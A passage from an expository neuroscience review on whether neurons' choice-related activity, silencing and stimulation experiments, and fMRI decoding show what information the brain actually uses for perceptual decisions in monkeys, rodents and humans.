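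Estimates of the weights are also very sensitive to small errors in the covariances. In the example with 100 neurons, a neuron with a weight of 1 has a covariance with d of 20.8, and a neuron with a weight of 0 has a covariance of 20. Overestimating the unread neuron's covariance by 4% would make it appear to have a weight of 1. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues therefore think researchers can realistically estimate only how the brain weights the few largest patterns of shared variation. They use these patterns, along with experiments that silence a brain area, to estimate the contributions of whole areas.

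Different combinations of weights and correlations can also produce the same choice probabilities. Some neurons in the dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd), which responds to self-motion, prefer one heading when a monkey sees the motion and the opposite heading when a platform moves the animal. In the visual task, these neurons fire less on average before the monkey chooses the heading they prefer visually. The brain may read them according to the heading they prefer during physical movement, or they may share variation with neurons that favour the other choice. In *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements*, Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis (2014) reproduced the pattern in simulations based on either explanation. Macke and Nienborg describe a later electrical stimulation experiment whose results seem to contradict the first explanation.

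### A test for optimal reading

The weights are hard to recover, but a researcher can test whether they are optimal without knowing the covariances. Pitkow and colleagues (2015), in *How Can Single Sensory Neurons Predict Behavior?*, applied such a test to monkeys that judged whether they were heading left or right of straight ahead.

Let f′ₖ be the change in neuron k's average spike count when the stimulus changes by one unit, for example one degree of heading. The neuron's threshold is ϑₖ = σₖ/f′ₖ, the stimulus difference that an observer could detect about 68% of the time from this neuron alone. For small differences between stimuli, the best weights are proportional to S⁻¹f′. They favour neurons that respond strongly to the stimulus and discount variation that the neurons share. When these weights go into the formula for choice correlation, Sw becomes SS⁻¹f′ = f′, so the covariances cancel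 in the numerator. The denominator still contains √(f′ᵀS⁻¹f′), but this is 1/ϑ, where ϑ is the animal's own threshold if it reads the neurons optimally. The result is

Cₖ = ϑ/ϑₖ.

If the monkey's threshold is 2° and a neuron's is 10°, the choice correlation should be 0.2 and the choice probability about 0.59. For a neuron with a threshold of 20°, these values should be 0.1 and 0.545. Optimal reading therefore predicts that more sensitive neurons have higher choice probabilities, as many experiments have found. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2021) stress in *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* that this test is much easier than measuring all the information in a population, because researchers can record the neurons one at a time.

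Pitkow and colleagues found that choice correlations were consistent with near-optimal reading in MSTd and in the vestibular and cerebellar nuclei, groups of neurons deep in the brain that process balance and movement. Their results also suggest why single neurons predict choices as well as they do. If each neuron added independent information, a large population would be far more precise than any single neuron, and optimal reading would make every choice correlation tiny. But some noise has exactly the same pattern across neurons as a real change in the stimulus. Averaging more neurons cannot remove this noise, which can enter as early as the sense organs, so it limits the animal's precision and keeps ϑ/ϑₖ large enough to measure.

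However, a neuron can pass the test even if the brain does not read it. Suppose neuron 1 has a threshold of 1°, and neuron 2 copies neuron 1 but adds noise, which gives it a threshold of 2°. An optimal reader ignores neuron 2 because it adds no information. Neuron 2 still has a correlation of 0.5 with neuron 1, and therefore with the decision, which is exactly the value that the test predicts. The ventral intraparietal area (VIP), which also responds to self-motion, may be a real example. Pitkow and colleagues report particularly large choice correlations there, but the area does not appear to influence the monkeys' behaviour.

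Failures can also be hard to notice. In the example with 100 neurons, if the unread neuron is as sensitive as the others, the test predicts a choice correlation of 0.456 for it, which is close to the actual value of 0.439.

The test can also miss information that is not in a neuron's average response. Yang and colleagues describe a model neuron that responds positively to an edge at its preferred orientation and negatively to the same edge with black and white reversed. If both versions are equally common, the average response carries no information about orientation, but the average squared response does. The neuron's information and choice correlation, as calculated above, may then both be zero. Yang and colleagues extended the test to squares and products of responses, and found that recordings from V1 in monkeys were consistent with near-optimal reading of this kind of information.

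### Feedback from the decision

The formula for Cₖ assumes that signals run from sensory neurons to the decision. Nienborg and Cumming (2009), in *Decision-related activity in sensory neurons reflects more than a neuron's causal effect*, tested whether this could be the whole explanation. Two monkeys judged whether a patch of dots was nearer or farther than its surroundings. The patch's depth changed at random 96 times a second for two seconds. In the analysed trials, it favoured neither answer on average. The researchers compared the depths that came before "near" and "far" choices to measure how much each moment of the stimulus influenced the monkeys.

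The monkeys relied mainly on the early part of the stimulus, so if neurons predicted the choice only by influencing it, choice probability should have been highest early in the trial and then fallen. The researchers recorded 76 neurons in V2. Among the 57 with a choice probability above 0.5, the average levelled off after about 500 milliseconds and did not fall.

Two other results support the same conclusion. When a larger reward was available, the monkeys made more use of the stimulus, but choice probability was lower. Neurons also responded about 16% more strongly to the same depths on trials that ended in their preferred choice. This was a change in gain, meaning that it multiplied the neuron's responses instead of adding a fixed number of spikes. Attention has a similar effect. Nienborg and Cumming suggest that a monkey may start a trial expecting "near", for example, and that this expectation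 both strengthens the responses of "near" neurons and makes a "near" answer more likely. A larger reward would reduce choice probability because the monkey would attend more to the stimulus and rely less on its expectation.

Nienborg and Cumming acknowledge that unread neurons might produce all these results without feedback if their correlations with the neurons the brain reads were complicated enough, but they consider feedback the simpler explanation. Either way, their results are hard to reconcile with the view that choice probability reflects only a neuron's own effect on the decision.

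A simulated network shows how influences in both directions can combine. One circuit represents sensory neurons, and the other accumulates evidence until it settles on a choice. When connections run only from the sensory circuit to the decision circuit, choice probability rises quickly and then decays, because new evidence has little effect once the decision circuit has nearly settled. With feedback connections but no shared variation in the sensory input, choice probability rises slowly as the decision forms and then levels off. With both feedback and shared variation, it rises quickly and stays high, as it does in MT, even though the decision depends mainly on early evidence.

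The model predicts that showing the same dots on every trial should reduce choice probability early in the trial but not late. Britten and colleagues had found no significant difference in choice probability between identical and varying dots over the whole trial. When their trials are split in half, however, choice probability in the first second was significantly higher with varying dots (0.532) than with identical dots (0.512). In the last second, it was 0.529 with varying dots and 0.533 with identical dots. Chance motion in the dots therefore accounts for part of the early choice probability. This supports the idea that monkeys rely on early evidence, but it does not show which neurons they use, because a neuron the brain does not read would respond to the same chance motion.

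Choice-related activity can persist after the stimulus ends. *Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding* examined the interval of at least 500 milliseconds between the end of the motion and the signal to respond. During this interval, choice probability exceeded 0.7 along a "choice axis", a weighted combination of MT activity. Small eye movements did not explain this result.

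Feedback can also reach neurons that respond to an irrelevant stimulus. In an experiment on mid-level visual areas, monkeys judged a feature at one of two locations, and their behaviour depended only on the stimulus at the relevant one. Decision-related feedback nevertheless affected neurons that respond to stimuli at either location. The task separated the decision from the plan for a particular movement, so preparation to move is unlikely to explain this effect.

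### The movement that reports the choice

In most of these tasks, however, the choice and the movement go together, since a monkey that decides "left" looks left. Laamerad, Liu and Pack (2023), in *Decision-related activity and movement selection in primate visual cortex*, separated the two by considering where each MT neuron's receptive field was. If a neuron prefers leftward motion and its receptive field is on the left, the monkey reports the neuron's preferred direction by looking towards the receptive field. They called such recording sites congruent. At incongruent sites, the monkey reports the preferred direction by looking away from the receptive field.

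The average choice probability was 0.527 at 64 congruent sites and 0.488 at 65 incongruent sites. The two types of site were equally sensitive to the stimulus, so their choice probabilities should have been similar if MT neurons predict choices because they supply evidence about motion. Neurons at both types of site tended to fire more before the monkey looked towards their receptive fields, even when this meant choosing the direction they did not prefer.

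The monkeys had learned this association during training. When they first practised with drifting stripes, choice probability was 0.513 at congruent sites and 0.512 at incongruent ones. After several weeks of training with moving dots, the values for the same stripes were 0.55 and 0.487. Silencing MT had little effect on performance before the training with dots but severely impaired it afterwards, yet the overall average choice probability hardly changed (0.511 before and 0.513 after). An average choice probability can therefore hide large changes in how neurons relate to behaviour.

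The difference between the two types of site appeared about 70 milliseconds after the stimulus, as early as the sensory response and long before the targets for the eye movement came on. This weakens the argument that early choice-related activity must reflect the effect of sensory evidence on the decision. The activity may still have had an effect, though. After the training with dots, silencing part of MT made the monkeys look away from the corresponding part of the visual field more often, and increasing its activity had the opposite effect. MT activity seems to have influenced the eye movement partly as a signal about where to look, regardless of which direction of motion the neurons preferred.

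Laamerad and colleagues do not think movement explains all choice probability. Most studies of MT find average choice probabilities above 0.5 without selecting neurons by the position of their receptive fields, and some find choice-related activity when the stimulus and the movement have no fixed relation. Laamerad and colleagues also used an unusually brief stimulus of 67 milliseconds, so movement may contribute a different amount in standard tasks.

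### Choice signals that do not match a neuron's tuning

A neuron that supplies evidence for its preferred stimulus should fire more before choices of that stimulus. To test this, experimenters need to know which stimulus the neuron prefers, and they often infer it from the neuron's average responses during the task. The monkey usually chooses correctly, so these averages mix the effect of the stimulus with the effect of the choice.

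Suppose a neuron fires 12 spikes for a leftward heading and 10 for a rightward one, plus 5 extra spikes whenever the monkey chooses "right". If the monkey is correct 90% of the time, the neuron averages 12.5 spikes for leftward headings and 14.5 for rightward headings. It appears to prefer rightward headings, although it fires more for leftward headings when the choice is the same. An experimenter who takes "right" as the preferred choice will find a choice probability above 0.5 and wrongly conclude that the neuron's choice signal agrees with its tuning, when the two are opposed.

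Recordings from MSTd and VIP suggest that this problem is common. For each neuron, researchers measured the correlation between firing and heading while controlling for choice, and between firing and choice while controlling for heading. Heading signals dominated in MSTd and choice signals in VIP. In seven of eight comparisons across areas, types of self-motion and data sets, the direction of a neuron's heading signal did not significantly predict the direction of its choice signal. The usual calculation of choice probability hides this lack of relationship, giving an average of 0.63 in a simulation of 300 neurons whose heading and choice signals were unrelated.

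Feedback easily explains a choice signal that opposes a neuron's tuning. Such a signal does not prove feedback, because (Sw)ₖ depends on which other neurons neuron k varies with, and those neurons may have a different preference. Still, the simulation shows that an average choice probability above 0.5 is weak evidence for a feedforward explanation in an area with strong choice signals.

The two monkeys that Goris and colleagues trained to judge orientation made similarly noisy judgements (3.4° and 2.8°), but their choice signals differed. In the first monkey, choice probability was 0.46 in V1 and 0.44 in V2, so neurons fired less when the monkey chose the neurons' preferred orientation. In the second, it was 0.50 in V1 and 0.51 in V2.

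The timing makes it unlikely that the first monkey's brain was simply reading its neurons' signals in reverse. The neurons distinguished the orientations from the start of their response, but they began to predict the choice only about 250 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared. The choice signal also emerged in V2 before V1, whereas visual information reaches V1 first. The signal was stronger in neurons whose activity rose in anticipation of the stimulus. Goris and colleagues think both monkeys decided early, and the first monkey's brain then reduced the activity of the neurons that had supported its choice.

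In that monkey, more sensitive neurons had choice probabilities slightly further below 0.5. Sensitivity can therefore be related to choice-related activity even if that activity comes after the decision. The second monkey may still have used its V1 and V2 neurons, because neurons that the brain reads can have choice probabilities very close to 0.5 if there are many of them and their noise correlations are weak or cancel out.

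### The case for a feedforward contribution

The decision's effect on sensory neurons may not explain all of their choice probability. Macke and Nienborg point out that electrical stimulation had shown that MT affects monkeys' judgements of motion before anyone measured choice probability there. If the brain reads MT neurons and their variation affects the decision, some of their choice probability must come from this influence, though researchers dispute how much.

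A sensory neuron can also receive feedback from the decision and still help cause it. In models where feedback strengthens the sensory activity that favours the emerging decision, that activity then influences the decision. Choice probability averaged over the trial therefore reflects both the neuron's effect on the decision and the decision's effect on the neuron. The sensory neurons lose their influence only if the animal commits to a choice before the stimulus ends, and even then their early activity can have contributed. The effect of stimulus duration that Pletenev and colleagues found in their meta-analysis is consistent with such a mixture.

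The results of Pitkow and colleagues in MSTd and the vestibular and cerebellar nuclei give some further support for a feedforward contribution. Optimal reading predicts a specific choice correlation for each neuron from two thresholds, and there is no obvious reason why feedback would produce the same values. Large choice correlations in VIP weaken this evidence, because VIP seems to have little influence on the same judgements. Macke and Nienborg see a broader pattern, in which silencing or stimulating neurons has effects that largely agree with choice correlations in early sensory areas but are often weak or absent in areas closer to movement, where choice signals are strong.

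Recording more neurons would help to separate some of these explanations, as would accounting for earlier trials. Previous choices can affect both a monkey's next choice and its neurons, but in one depth-judgement task, accounting for trial history left the correlation between V2 activity and the choice about the same. Other explanations can fit the same recordings equally well. Macke and Nienborg note that the correlation can be identical whether the neuron influences the choice or the choice influences the neuron, and that most of a neuron's inputs come from cells that nobody is recording. Researchers need further assumptions, a task with special properties, or an experiment that changes the activity directly to distinguish between these possibilities.

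## What happens to decisions when a brain area is silenced or stimulated?

Neuroscientists test whether neurons affect a decision by changing the neurons' activity and observing the effect on behaviour. They can stimulate neurons by passing a current through an electrode, or silence them with a drug or light.

### Stimulating neurons in MT

Salzman, Britten and Newsome stimulated small groups of MT neurons while monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) describe the results in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, alongside earlier experiments in which they damaged MT. Neurons with similar preferred directions sit together in columns, so a weak current mostly affects neurons that favour one direction. The researchers chose sites where the preferred direction stayed the same over at least 150 micrometres, and used a current that directly activates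 neurons within about 85 micrometres of the electrode tip. They applied it on a random half of the trials, for as long as the dots were visible.

They tested 62 sites in three monkeys. Stimulation significantly changed the monkeys' choices at 30 sites, and at 29 of these the monkeys chose the neurons' preferred direction more often. To measure the size of the effect, the researchers used logistic regression, which in its simplest form is

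ln[p/(1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁c + b₂s.

p is the probability of choosing the preferred direction, c is the coherence (positive for the preferred direction and negative for the null direction), and s is 1 on stimulated trials and 0 on the others. The ratio b₂/b₁ is the change in coherence that would have had the same effect as the current. It was 7.7% in one experiment and 20.1% in another. These are large effects, since a trained monkey can judge the direction fairly reliably at about 6% coherence.

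Such a shift is stronger evidence than a general impairment. Suppose b₀ is 0 and b₁ is 0.1 per percentage point of coherence. The table compares a shift of 7.7% with a halving of sensitivity (b₁), for dots at 10% coherence.

| | Correct, preferred direction | Correct, null direction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Shift of 7.7% towards the preferred direction | 85% | 56% | 71% |
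| Sensitivity halved | 62% | 62% | 62% |

A monkey's sensitivity can halve because it is drowsy or because of damage to an area that only keeps other areas working. This made the lesion results of Newsome and his colleagues hard to interpret. The day after they injected a neurotoxin into MT, a monkey needed 3 to 8 times as much coherent motion as before. The deficit affected only the opposite half of the visual field, and the monkey could still judge the orientation of faint stationary stripes there. But Newsome and colleagues point out that MT might only have supplied a "tonic, nonspecific drive" to another area that held the signals about direction.

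That explanation does not predict that choices would shift towards the preferred direction of whichever neurons the electrode reaches. In one case, the researchers stimulated two sites 250 micrometres apart with opposite preferred directions, and the monkey's choices shifted in opposite directions. The effect mostly disappeared when the dots were outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons respond to. The current is also unlikely to have simply triggered an eye movement, because the eye movement used to report the preferred direction varied widely from site to site. The experiment therefore comes close to a direct test of use, since changing the neurons' activity shifted decisions towards the direction that activity represents.

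Stimulation shows that the rest of the brain treats extra MT activity as evidence of motion, but not that the brain needs MT to judge motion. Fetsch, Odean and colleagues tested the opposite intervention in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT* (2018). They used light to suppress small clusters of MT neurons with similar preferred directions, after injecting a virus that made the neurons produce a pump that inhibits them under red light. When the light reduced activity at a site by more than about 45%, the monkeys chose the neurons' preferred direction less often, an effect equivalent to a 2.1% change in motion coherence. On some trials the monkeys could also take a small but certain reward instead of risking a larger one on their judgement, and the pattern of these choices shifted in the same direction. The effects were small and faded over tens of minutes.

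### Silencing MT and LIP

*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) compared MT with LIP, the area whose neurons fire when a monkey plans an eye movement. Many neuroscientists thought LIP added up the motion evidence from MT, because LIP activity rises gradually during the stimulus, and faster when the motion is stronger. The researchers first confirmed this pattern in two monkeys and measured choice probability in both areas. They then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons for hours, where they had found the most typical MT or LIP neurons.

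| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Mean choice probability | 0.54 (90 neurons) | 0.70 (96 neurons) |
| Sessions with the area silenced | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (p = 0.16) |

By the formula for choice correlation, these choice probabilities correspond to values of about 0.09 in MT and 0.44 in LIP. Using these values to rank the areas by their contribution would give the wrong order. Silencing LIP did not significantly bias the monkeys towards one answer either, and it did not change how much weight they gave to early and late motion. With MT silenced, performance recovered when the researchers moved the dots to a part of the visual field that the drug had not affected, so the monkeys had not simply lost interest in the task.

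The null result in LIP is informative only if the drug worked. Electrodes about a millimetre from the injection showed that the neurons had stopped firing, and Katz and colleagues estimate that the drug silenced a sphere with a radius of about 2.5 millimetres. In every session, the monkeys also did a second task. Two targets flashed briefly at random positions, and after a delay the monkey could look at the remembered position of either one for a reward. With LIP silenced, the monkeys chose targets on the side opposite the silenced area 8.88% less often, and their eye movements to that side landed 0.36° further from the target. The drug was therefore strong enough to affect a choice between two places, although it had no measurable effect on judgements of motion.

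Katz and colleagues looked for signs that another area had taken over from LIP, but found no change in performance within sessions or from one session to the next. In six further sessions they put both choice targets on the side that the silenced LIP represents, so that the intact LIP in the other hemisphere could contribute less, and still saw no clear effect. They accept that LIP may contribute to decisions together with areas that can do the same job. The silenced part of the visual field also contained a choice target but not the dots, so the result does not show what LIP contributes when the evidence appears there.

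### A deficit that fades

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales* that earlier experiments silenced too little of LIP and averaged over too many trials. They first mapped the neurons that stay active while a monkey remembers where to look, which covered a strip 6 to 10 millimetres long and 3 to 7 millimetres wide. They then silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had. Three monkeys received the drug muscimol. In the fourth, they used a virus to make the neurons produce a receptor that silences them when the animal receives the drug clozapine.

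Two of the monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the first 100 trials after silencing, all four chose the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP less often. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they were right on about 60% of early trials when that target was correct and 80–100% when the other was. The bias shrank over a few hundred trials and had almost vanished after 500, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias was also weaker in later sessions.

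An average over a whole session can hide a temporary deficit. If the bias starts at 20 percentage points, falls steadily to zero over 500 trials and stays there for another 1,000, the average is only 3.3 percentage points. But this does not fully explain the result of Katz and colleagues, who looked for changes within sessions and found none. Another possible reason is that Katz and colleagues silenced a smaller volume. Jeurissen and colleagues also suggest that the display Katz and colleagues used, with its highly visible moving elements, may have given the monkeys less reason to add up evidence over time.

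It is also unclear what ability the monkeys lost. Silencing LIP mainly produced a bias, and its effects on sensitivity differed between animals. Jeurissen and colleagues compare the bias to the effect of making one answer less likely or less valuable. They think silencing LIP in one hemisphere would produce a bias even if the area accumulates evidence, because LIP in the other hemisphere still represents the evidence for both answers. But a monkey that neglects one side of space would show the same bias. Two of the monkeys still avoided treats on the affected side at the end of the experiment, after their bias in the trained task had faded. The experiment is good evidence that LIP can influence these choices, but much weaker evidence that it computes them.

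### The puzzle of heading perception

Two other areas show a similar mismatch. When monkeys judge their heading, neurons in VIP predict their choices better than neurons in MSTd, even though individual neurons in the two areas are about equally sensitive. Yet silencing MSTd makes the monkeys' judgements considerably worse, while silencing VIP has no significant effect. The recordings and the silencing experiments in VIP had used different animals, so Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues also tested another monkey, silencing sites where they had already found high choice correlations, and got much the same result.

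Stimulation also supports a role for MSTd. *Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex for roll perception* (2022) describes a site whose neurons preferred clockwise rotation and rightward motion. Stimulating the site made a monkey report "clockwise" more often when judging rotation and "rightward" more often when judging direction.

The simplest conclusion is that the brain reads MSTd and ignores VIP. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues show that this does not follow. They treat each area as supplying one estimate of the heading, and the monkey's final estimate as a weighted sum:

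ŝ = a_M ŝ_M + a_V ŝ_V, with a_M + a_V = 1,

where M stands for MSTd and V for VIP. If the two estimates have variances ε_M and ε_V and covariance ε_MV, the variance of the final estimate is

ε = a_M²ε_M + a_V²ε_V + 2a_M a_V ε_MV,

and the monkey's threshold is √ε. Silencing VIP leaves only the MSTd estimate, so the threshold becomes √ε_M. Silencing MSTd makes it √ε_V.

Choice correlations provide the other constraint. In each area, the researchers divided the measured choice correlations by the values that optimal reading predicts. When the monkeys were physically moved, this ratio, β, was 1.11 in MSTd, which is consistent with optimal reading, and 2.37 in VIP, which is not. In the model,

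β_M = (a_M ε_M + a_V ε_MV)/ε,

and β_V has the same form with M and V exchanged. If the noise in the two areas is unrelated, the equations reduce to

a_M/a_V = (β_M/β_V) × (ε_V/ε_M).

The ratio of the weights then depends on both the choice correlations and the effects of silencing, so estimating it requires both kinds of data.

Nobody had measured how noise is correlated between the two areas, so Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues tried two assumptions about these correlations. In the "extensive information" model, the total information grows with the number of neurons. In the "limited information" model, noise that mimics a real change in heading limits the total. The table gives the fitted values for physical motion, and its two rows of relative thresholds follow from those values and the formula for ε.

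| | Extensive information | Limited information |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the MSTd estimate | 15 | 5 |
| Variance of the VIP estimate | 45 | 38 |
| Covariance | 0 | 10 |
| Optimal weight of MSTd relative to VIP | 2.8 | 9 |
| Inferred weight of MSTd relative to VIP | 0.8 | 14 |
| Threshold with VIP silenced, relative to normal | 0.94 | 1.07 |
| Threshold with MSTd silenced, relative to normal | 1.63 | 2.95 |

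Both models reproduce the puzzling result, but they imply that the brain reads the two areas in opposite ways. In the model with extensive information, the brain gives VIP too much weight, about 56% of the total, although VIP's estimate has three times the variance of MSTd's. Silencing VIP removes some information but leaves the decision to the more precise MSTd estimate, and these effects nearly cancel. An area can therefore have more than half the weight in a decision even if silencing it causes no measurable deficit.

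In the limited-information model, the brain gives VIP a slightly negative weight. The ratios in the table ignore this sign. VIP shares so much noise with MSTd that subtracting a little of VIP's estimate cancels some of that noise, but the brain subtracts less than it should. Losing VIP hardly affects decisions because its weight is so small.

The limited-information scheme seems more plausible because the extensive-information scheme requires the brain to discard most of the available information. With even weak noise correlations between the areas, the extensive-information scheme would also predict that silencing VIP improves performance. Researchers could distinguish the two schemes by silencing VIP and recording from MSTd. Choice correlations in MSTd should change by a factor of 2.2 under the extensive-information scheme and stay about the same (a factor of 0.9) under the limited-information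 scheme. Neither scheme includes feedback, so the inferred weights could be wrong in both if the high choice correlations in VIP come from a decision that forms elsewhere.

### Choice signals in an area that cannot fire

Experimenters can also record from an area while it is silent. Muscimol stops neurons from firing, but they still receive input from other areas. Electrodes can detect some of this input in the local field potential, the summed electrical activity of the surrounding tissue. In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou and colleagues calculated choice probability from the power of the field potential in different frequency bands, before and after muscimol. They recorded from MT in two monkeys that judged motion, and from V4, a visual area that responds to form, in two others that judged whether a noisy pattern was circular or radial.

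| Frequency band | Choice probability before silencing | Choice probability after silencing |
|---|---|---|
| High gamma (70–150 Hz) | 0.521 | 0.501 |
| Low gamma (30–70 Hz) | 0.526 | 0.521 |

Neurons in MT and V4 influence the rest of the brain by firing, so once they are silent, their activity cannot affect the decision. The low-gamma signal that remains must come from somewhere else. It could be feedback from the decision, or variation that MT and V4 share with other areas, some of which may help cause the decision. Timing did not distinguish between these sources, because choice signals appeared after about 100 to 116 milliseconds in all frequency bands, with no reliable differences.

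Hou and colleagues interpret the loss of the high-gamma signal as evidence that it reflects sensory information on its way to the decision. This inference is weaker because high-gamma power closely follows the firing of nearby neurons. A choice signal in it should therefore disappear when those neurons stop firing, whether they were influencing the decision or only receiving feedback from it. The researchers add that silencing had not simply erased the sensory information, since a decoder could still identify the stimulus from high-gamma activity about as well as before. But in MT the decoder's accuracy was only 57% before silencing and 52% afterwards (chance is 50%).

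The data have other limits. The study is mainly a reanalysis of earlier experiments, with 14 sessions before and after silencing. Muscimol reduced the power of the field potential by 76%, which could make a weak signal harder to detect, although the low-gamma signal persisted despite a similar loss. The monkeys performed worse after the injection, so the researchers compared easier stimuli after silencing with harder ones before it. A test of whether the effect of silencing on high-gamma choice probability varied across stages of the trial was only just significant (p = 0.049).

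Hou and colleagues also calculated choice probability differently from usual. Before comparing the trials that ended in each choice, they subtracted the median power for that choice and divided by the spread. If power were higher by a constant amount before one choice, this would remove the difference and give 0.5, whereas ordinary choice probability would be above 0.5. The reported values therefore reflect differences in the shape of the two distributions and are not directly comparable with choice probabilities from spikes.

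### How silencing can mislead

Compensation can make an important area look unimportant, and it can happen much faster than it did in LIP. When Fetsch and colleagues suppressed MT with light, behaviour was largely unaffected if the dots and the suppression lasted longer than 350 milliseconds. An experimenter who used only long stimuli would have concluded that these neurons hardly mattered. A deficit that appears at first and then fades suggests compensation, so the earliest trials are the most informative.

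If two areas are redundant, silencing one may cause no deficit even at the start, because the other already does the same job. *Methods matter*, a review of interference techniques, gives the example of the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, which both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. Permanent damage to either one disrupts eye movements only temporarily, but damage to both causes lasting problems. Experiments that remove one area at a time can therefore miss the contribution of both. The deficit also depends on how much tissue is silenced. *What can we learn from inactivation studies*, a review of work on auditory cortex, warns that a small spared part of an area may be enough to support a behaviour, whereas a drug that spreads into neighbouring areas can exaggerate the deficit.

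Silencing can also make an area look more important than it is, by disrupting other areas that depend on its input. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) compared temporary silencing with permanent damage. Temporarily silencing the motor cortex of rats severely disrupted movements they had learned, and silencing Nif, a small brain area in songbirds, severely disrupted their courtship songs. Yet both skills recover on their own after permanent damage to the same areas. In the songbirds, the researchers traced the disruption to HVC, an area that controls song and receives input from Nif. Suddenly losing this input disturbed HVC, but both HVC and the song returned to normal within days of permanent damage to Nif. HVC could evidently support the song without Nif, but needed time to recover first. The researchers demonstrated this mechanism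 only in the birds, so the rats may have recovered for a different reason.

The pattern of errors can reveal such indirect effects. Nam, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Somatosensory cortex shapes perceptual decision bias via the superior colliculus*, trained mice to report whether something had moved one of their whiskers. Silencing the touch cortex opposite the whisker made the mice say "yes" less often both when there was a stimulus and when there was none, which indicates a bias toward "no". Silencing the cortex on the same side as the whisker made them say "yes" more often. Silencing both sides largely cancelled the bias and left only a small loss of sensitivity. Damage to the superior colliculus eliminated the effect of silencing the cortex. Most of the deficit therefore came from an imbalance in the signals reaching the colliculus, and only a small part from the loss of sensory information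 in the cortex.

Recovery after permanent damage to an area may mean that the area never contributed directly, as *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity manipulations* points out, or that another area has learned to replace it. Monkeys with small lesions in MT returned to their previous performance within a week, although stimulating MT shifts monkeys' judgements toward the direction its neurons prefer. After a complete lesion of MT on one side, the deficit shrank but never disappeared.

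## Does decoding from fMRI show what the brain uses?

Researchers can seldom silence or stimulate a small area of a healthy person's brain, as they can with a monkey's. Much of what they know about information in the human brain therefore comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records activity across the whole brain without surgery. Since the early 2000s, they have trained classifiers to predict from these recordings what a person is looking at, remembering or deciding. The predictions are often right, but the brain may not use the information the classifiers rely on.

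### From blood flow to a classifier

fMRI measures neural activity indirectly, through the oxygen in the blood. Dubois (2013), in *Studying Conscious and Unconscious Vision with fMRI*, describes the steps. When neurons become more active, nearby blood vessels widen and bring more oxygen than the neurons consume. The extra flow washes out deoxygenated haemoglobin, which makes the magnetic resonance signal decay faster, so the signal gets stronger. The scanner measures this change, which takes several seconds, in each voxel, a small box of tissue. In human studies, a voxel is typically more than 2 millimetres across and contains hundreds of thousands of neurons.

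Older analyses average the signal over the voxels in a region, whereas multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA) keeps the voxels separate. Suppose a region has two voxels whose responses are 3 and 1 for faces, and 1 and 3 for houses. The average is 2 in both cases, but the first response minus the second is +2 for faces and −2 for houses.

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, explain the standard procedure using an imaginary experiment in which people view stripes of two orientations. The researchers choose a region, for example part of V1, and treat the responses of its N voxels on one trial as a point x in a space with N dimensions. A linear classifier works like a linear probe, with voxel responses in place of activations. It computes

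g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N + b

and picks one orientation if g(x) is positive and the other if it is negative. The points where g(x) = 0 form the decision boundary. The researchers fit the weights on part of the data and test them on the rest, then repeat this until every part has served as test data. If the average accuracy is reliably above chance (50% for two orientations), the voxel patterns contain information about orientation.

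MVPA can detect information that averaging misses. In 2001, Haxby and colleagues used it to study the ventral temporal cortex, which responds to objects. Neuroscientists had described the fusiform face area, part of this cortex, as a specialised module for faces. Their classifier could still identify faces when Haxby and colleagues left that area out of the analysis.

### The decoder's dictum

Many neuroscientists treat successful decoding as strong evidence about what a pattern of activity represents. Ritchie and colleagues call this inference the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false. They use "represent" to mean that the activity carries information and plays a role in the brain because of that information, so the dictum is partly a claim about what the brain uses. They find the dictum in influential experiments and reviews, but note that other studies use decoding only to show,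 for example, that attention affects V1.

The best argument for the dictum starts from the fact that when a brain region passes on information through a pattern of activity, later neurons must be able to extract it. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs, much as a linear classifier does, so a single neuron with access to the same pattern could extract in one step whatever a linear classifier can. Researchers avoid more powerful, nonlinear classifiers because these might recover information that the brain could reach only after much more processing. A linear classifier seems to be a fair substitute for the neurons that receive the pattern.

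But a linear classifier can also exploit differences that the brain ignores. V1 is an example because neuroscientists already know how its neurons encode orientation. Neurons that prefer similar orientations sit together in columns, on a scale of about 2 millimetres in humans. Classifiers can decode orientation from V1 even though voxels are coarser than this and should blur the columns together. This may work because each voxel happens to contain slightly more neurons that prefer one orientation than another. The classifier may instead rely on large-scale biases in V1's map of the visual field, or on responses to the edges of the stimulus. V1 does represent orientation, but successful decoding is poor evidence of this if the classifier relies on how voxels happen to divide up the tissue.

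Comparing decoding accuracy across regions does not show which region the brain relies on more. In a study that Ritchie and colleagues cite, a classifier identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from V5/MT+, the human counterpart of monkey MT. Yet most neurons in MT+ are tuned to direction, compared with fewer than half in V1, and stimulating MT in monkeys shifts their judgements of motion. A later study found a direction-related bias in the voxel responses of V1 and its neighbours but not in MT+, which could explain the difference in accuracy. The difference would then reflect how neurons are arranged within voxels.

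### Connecting patterns to behaviour

De Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, distinguish information that an experimenter can extract from information that the rest of the cortex receives. One way to look for the second kind is to check whether the classifier's performance varies with the person's from trial to trial.

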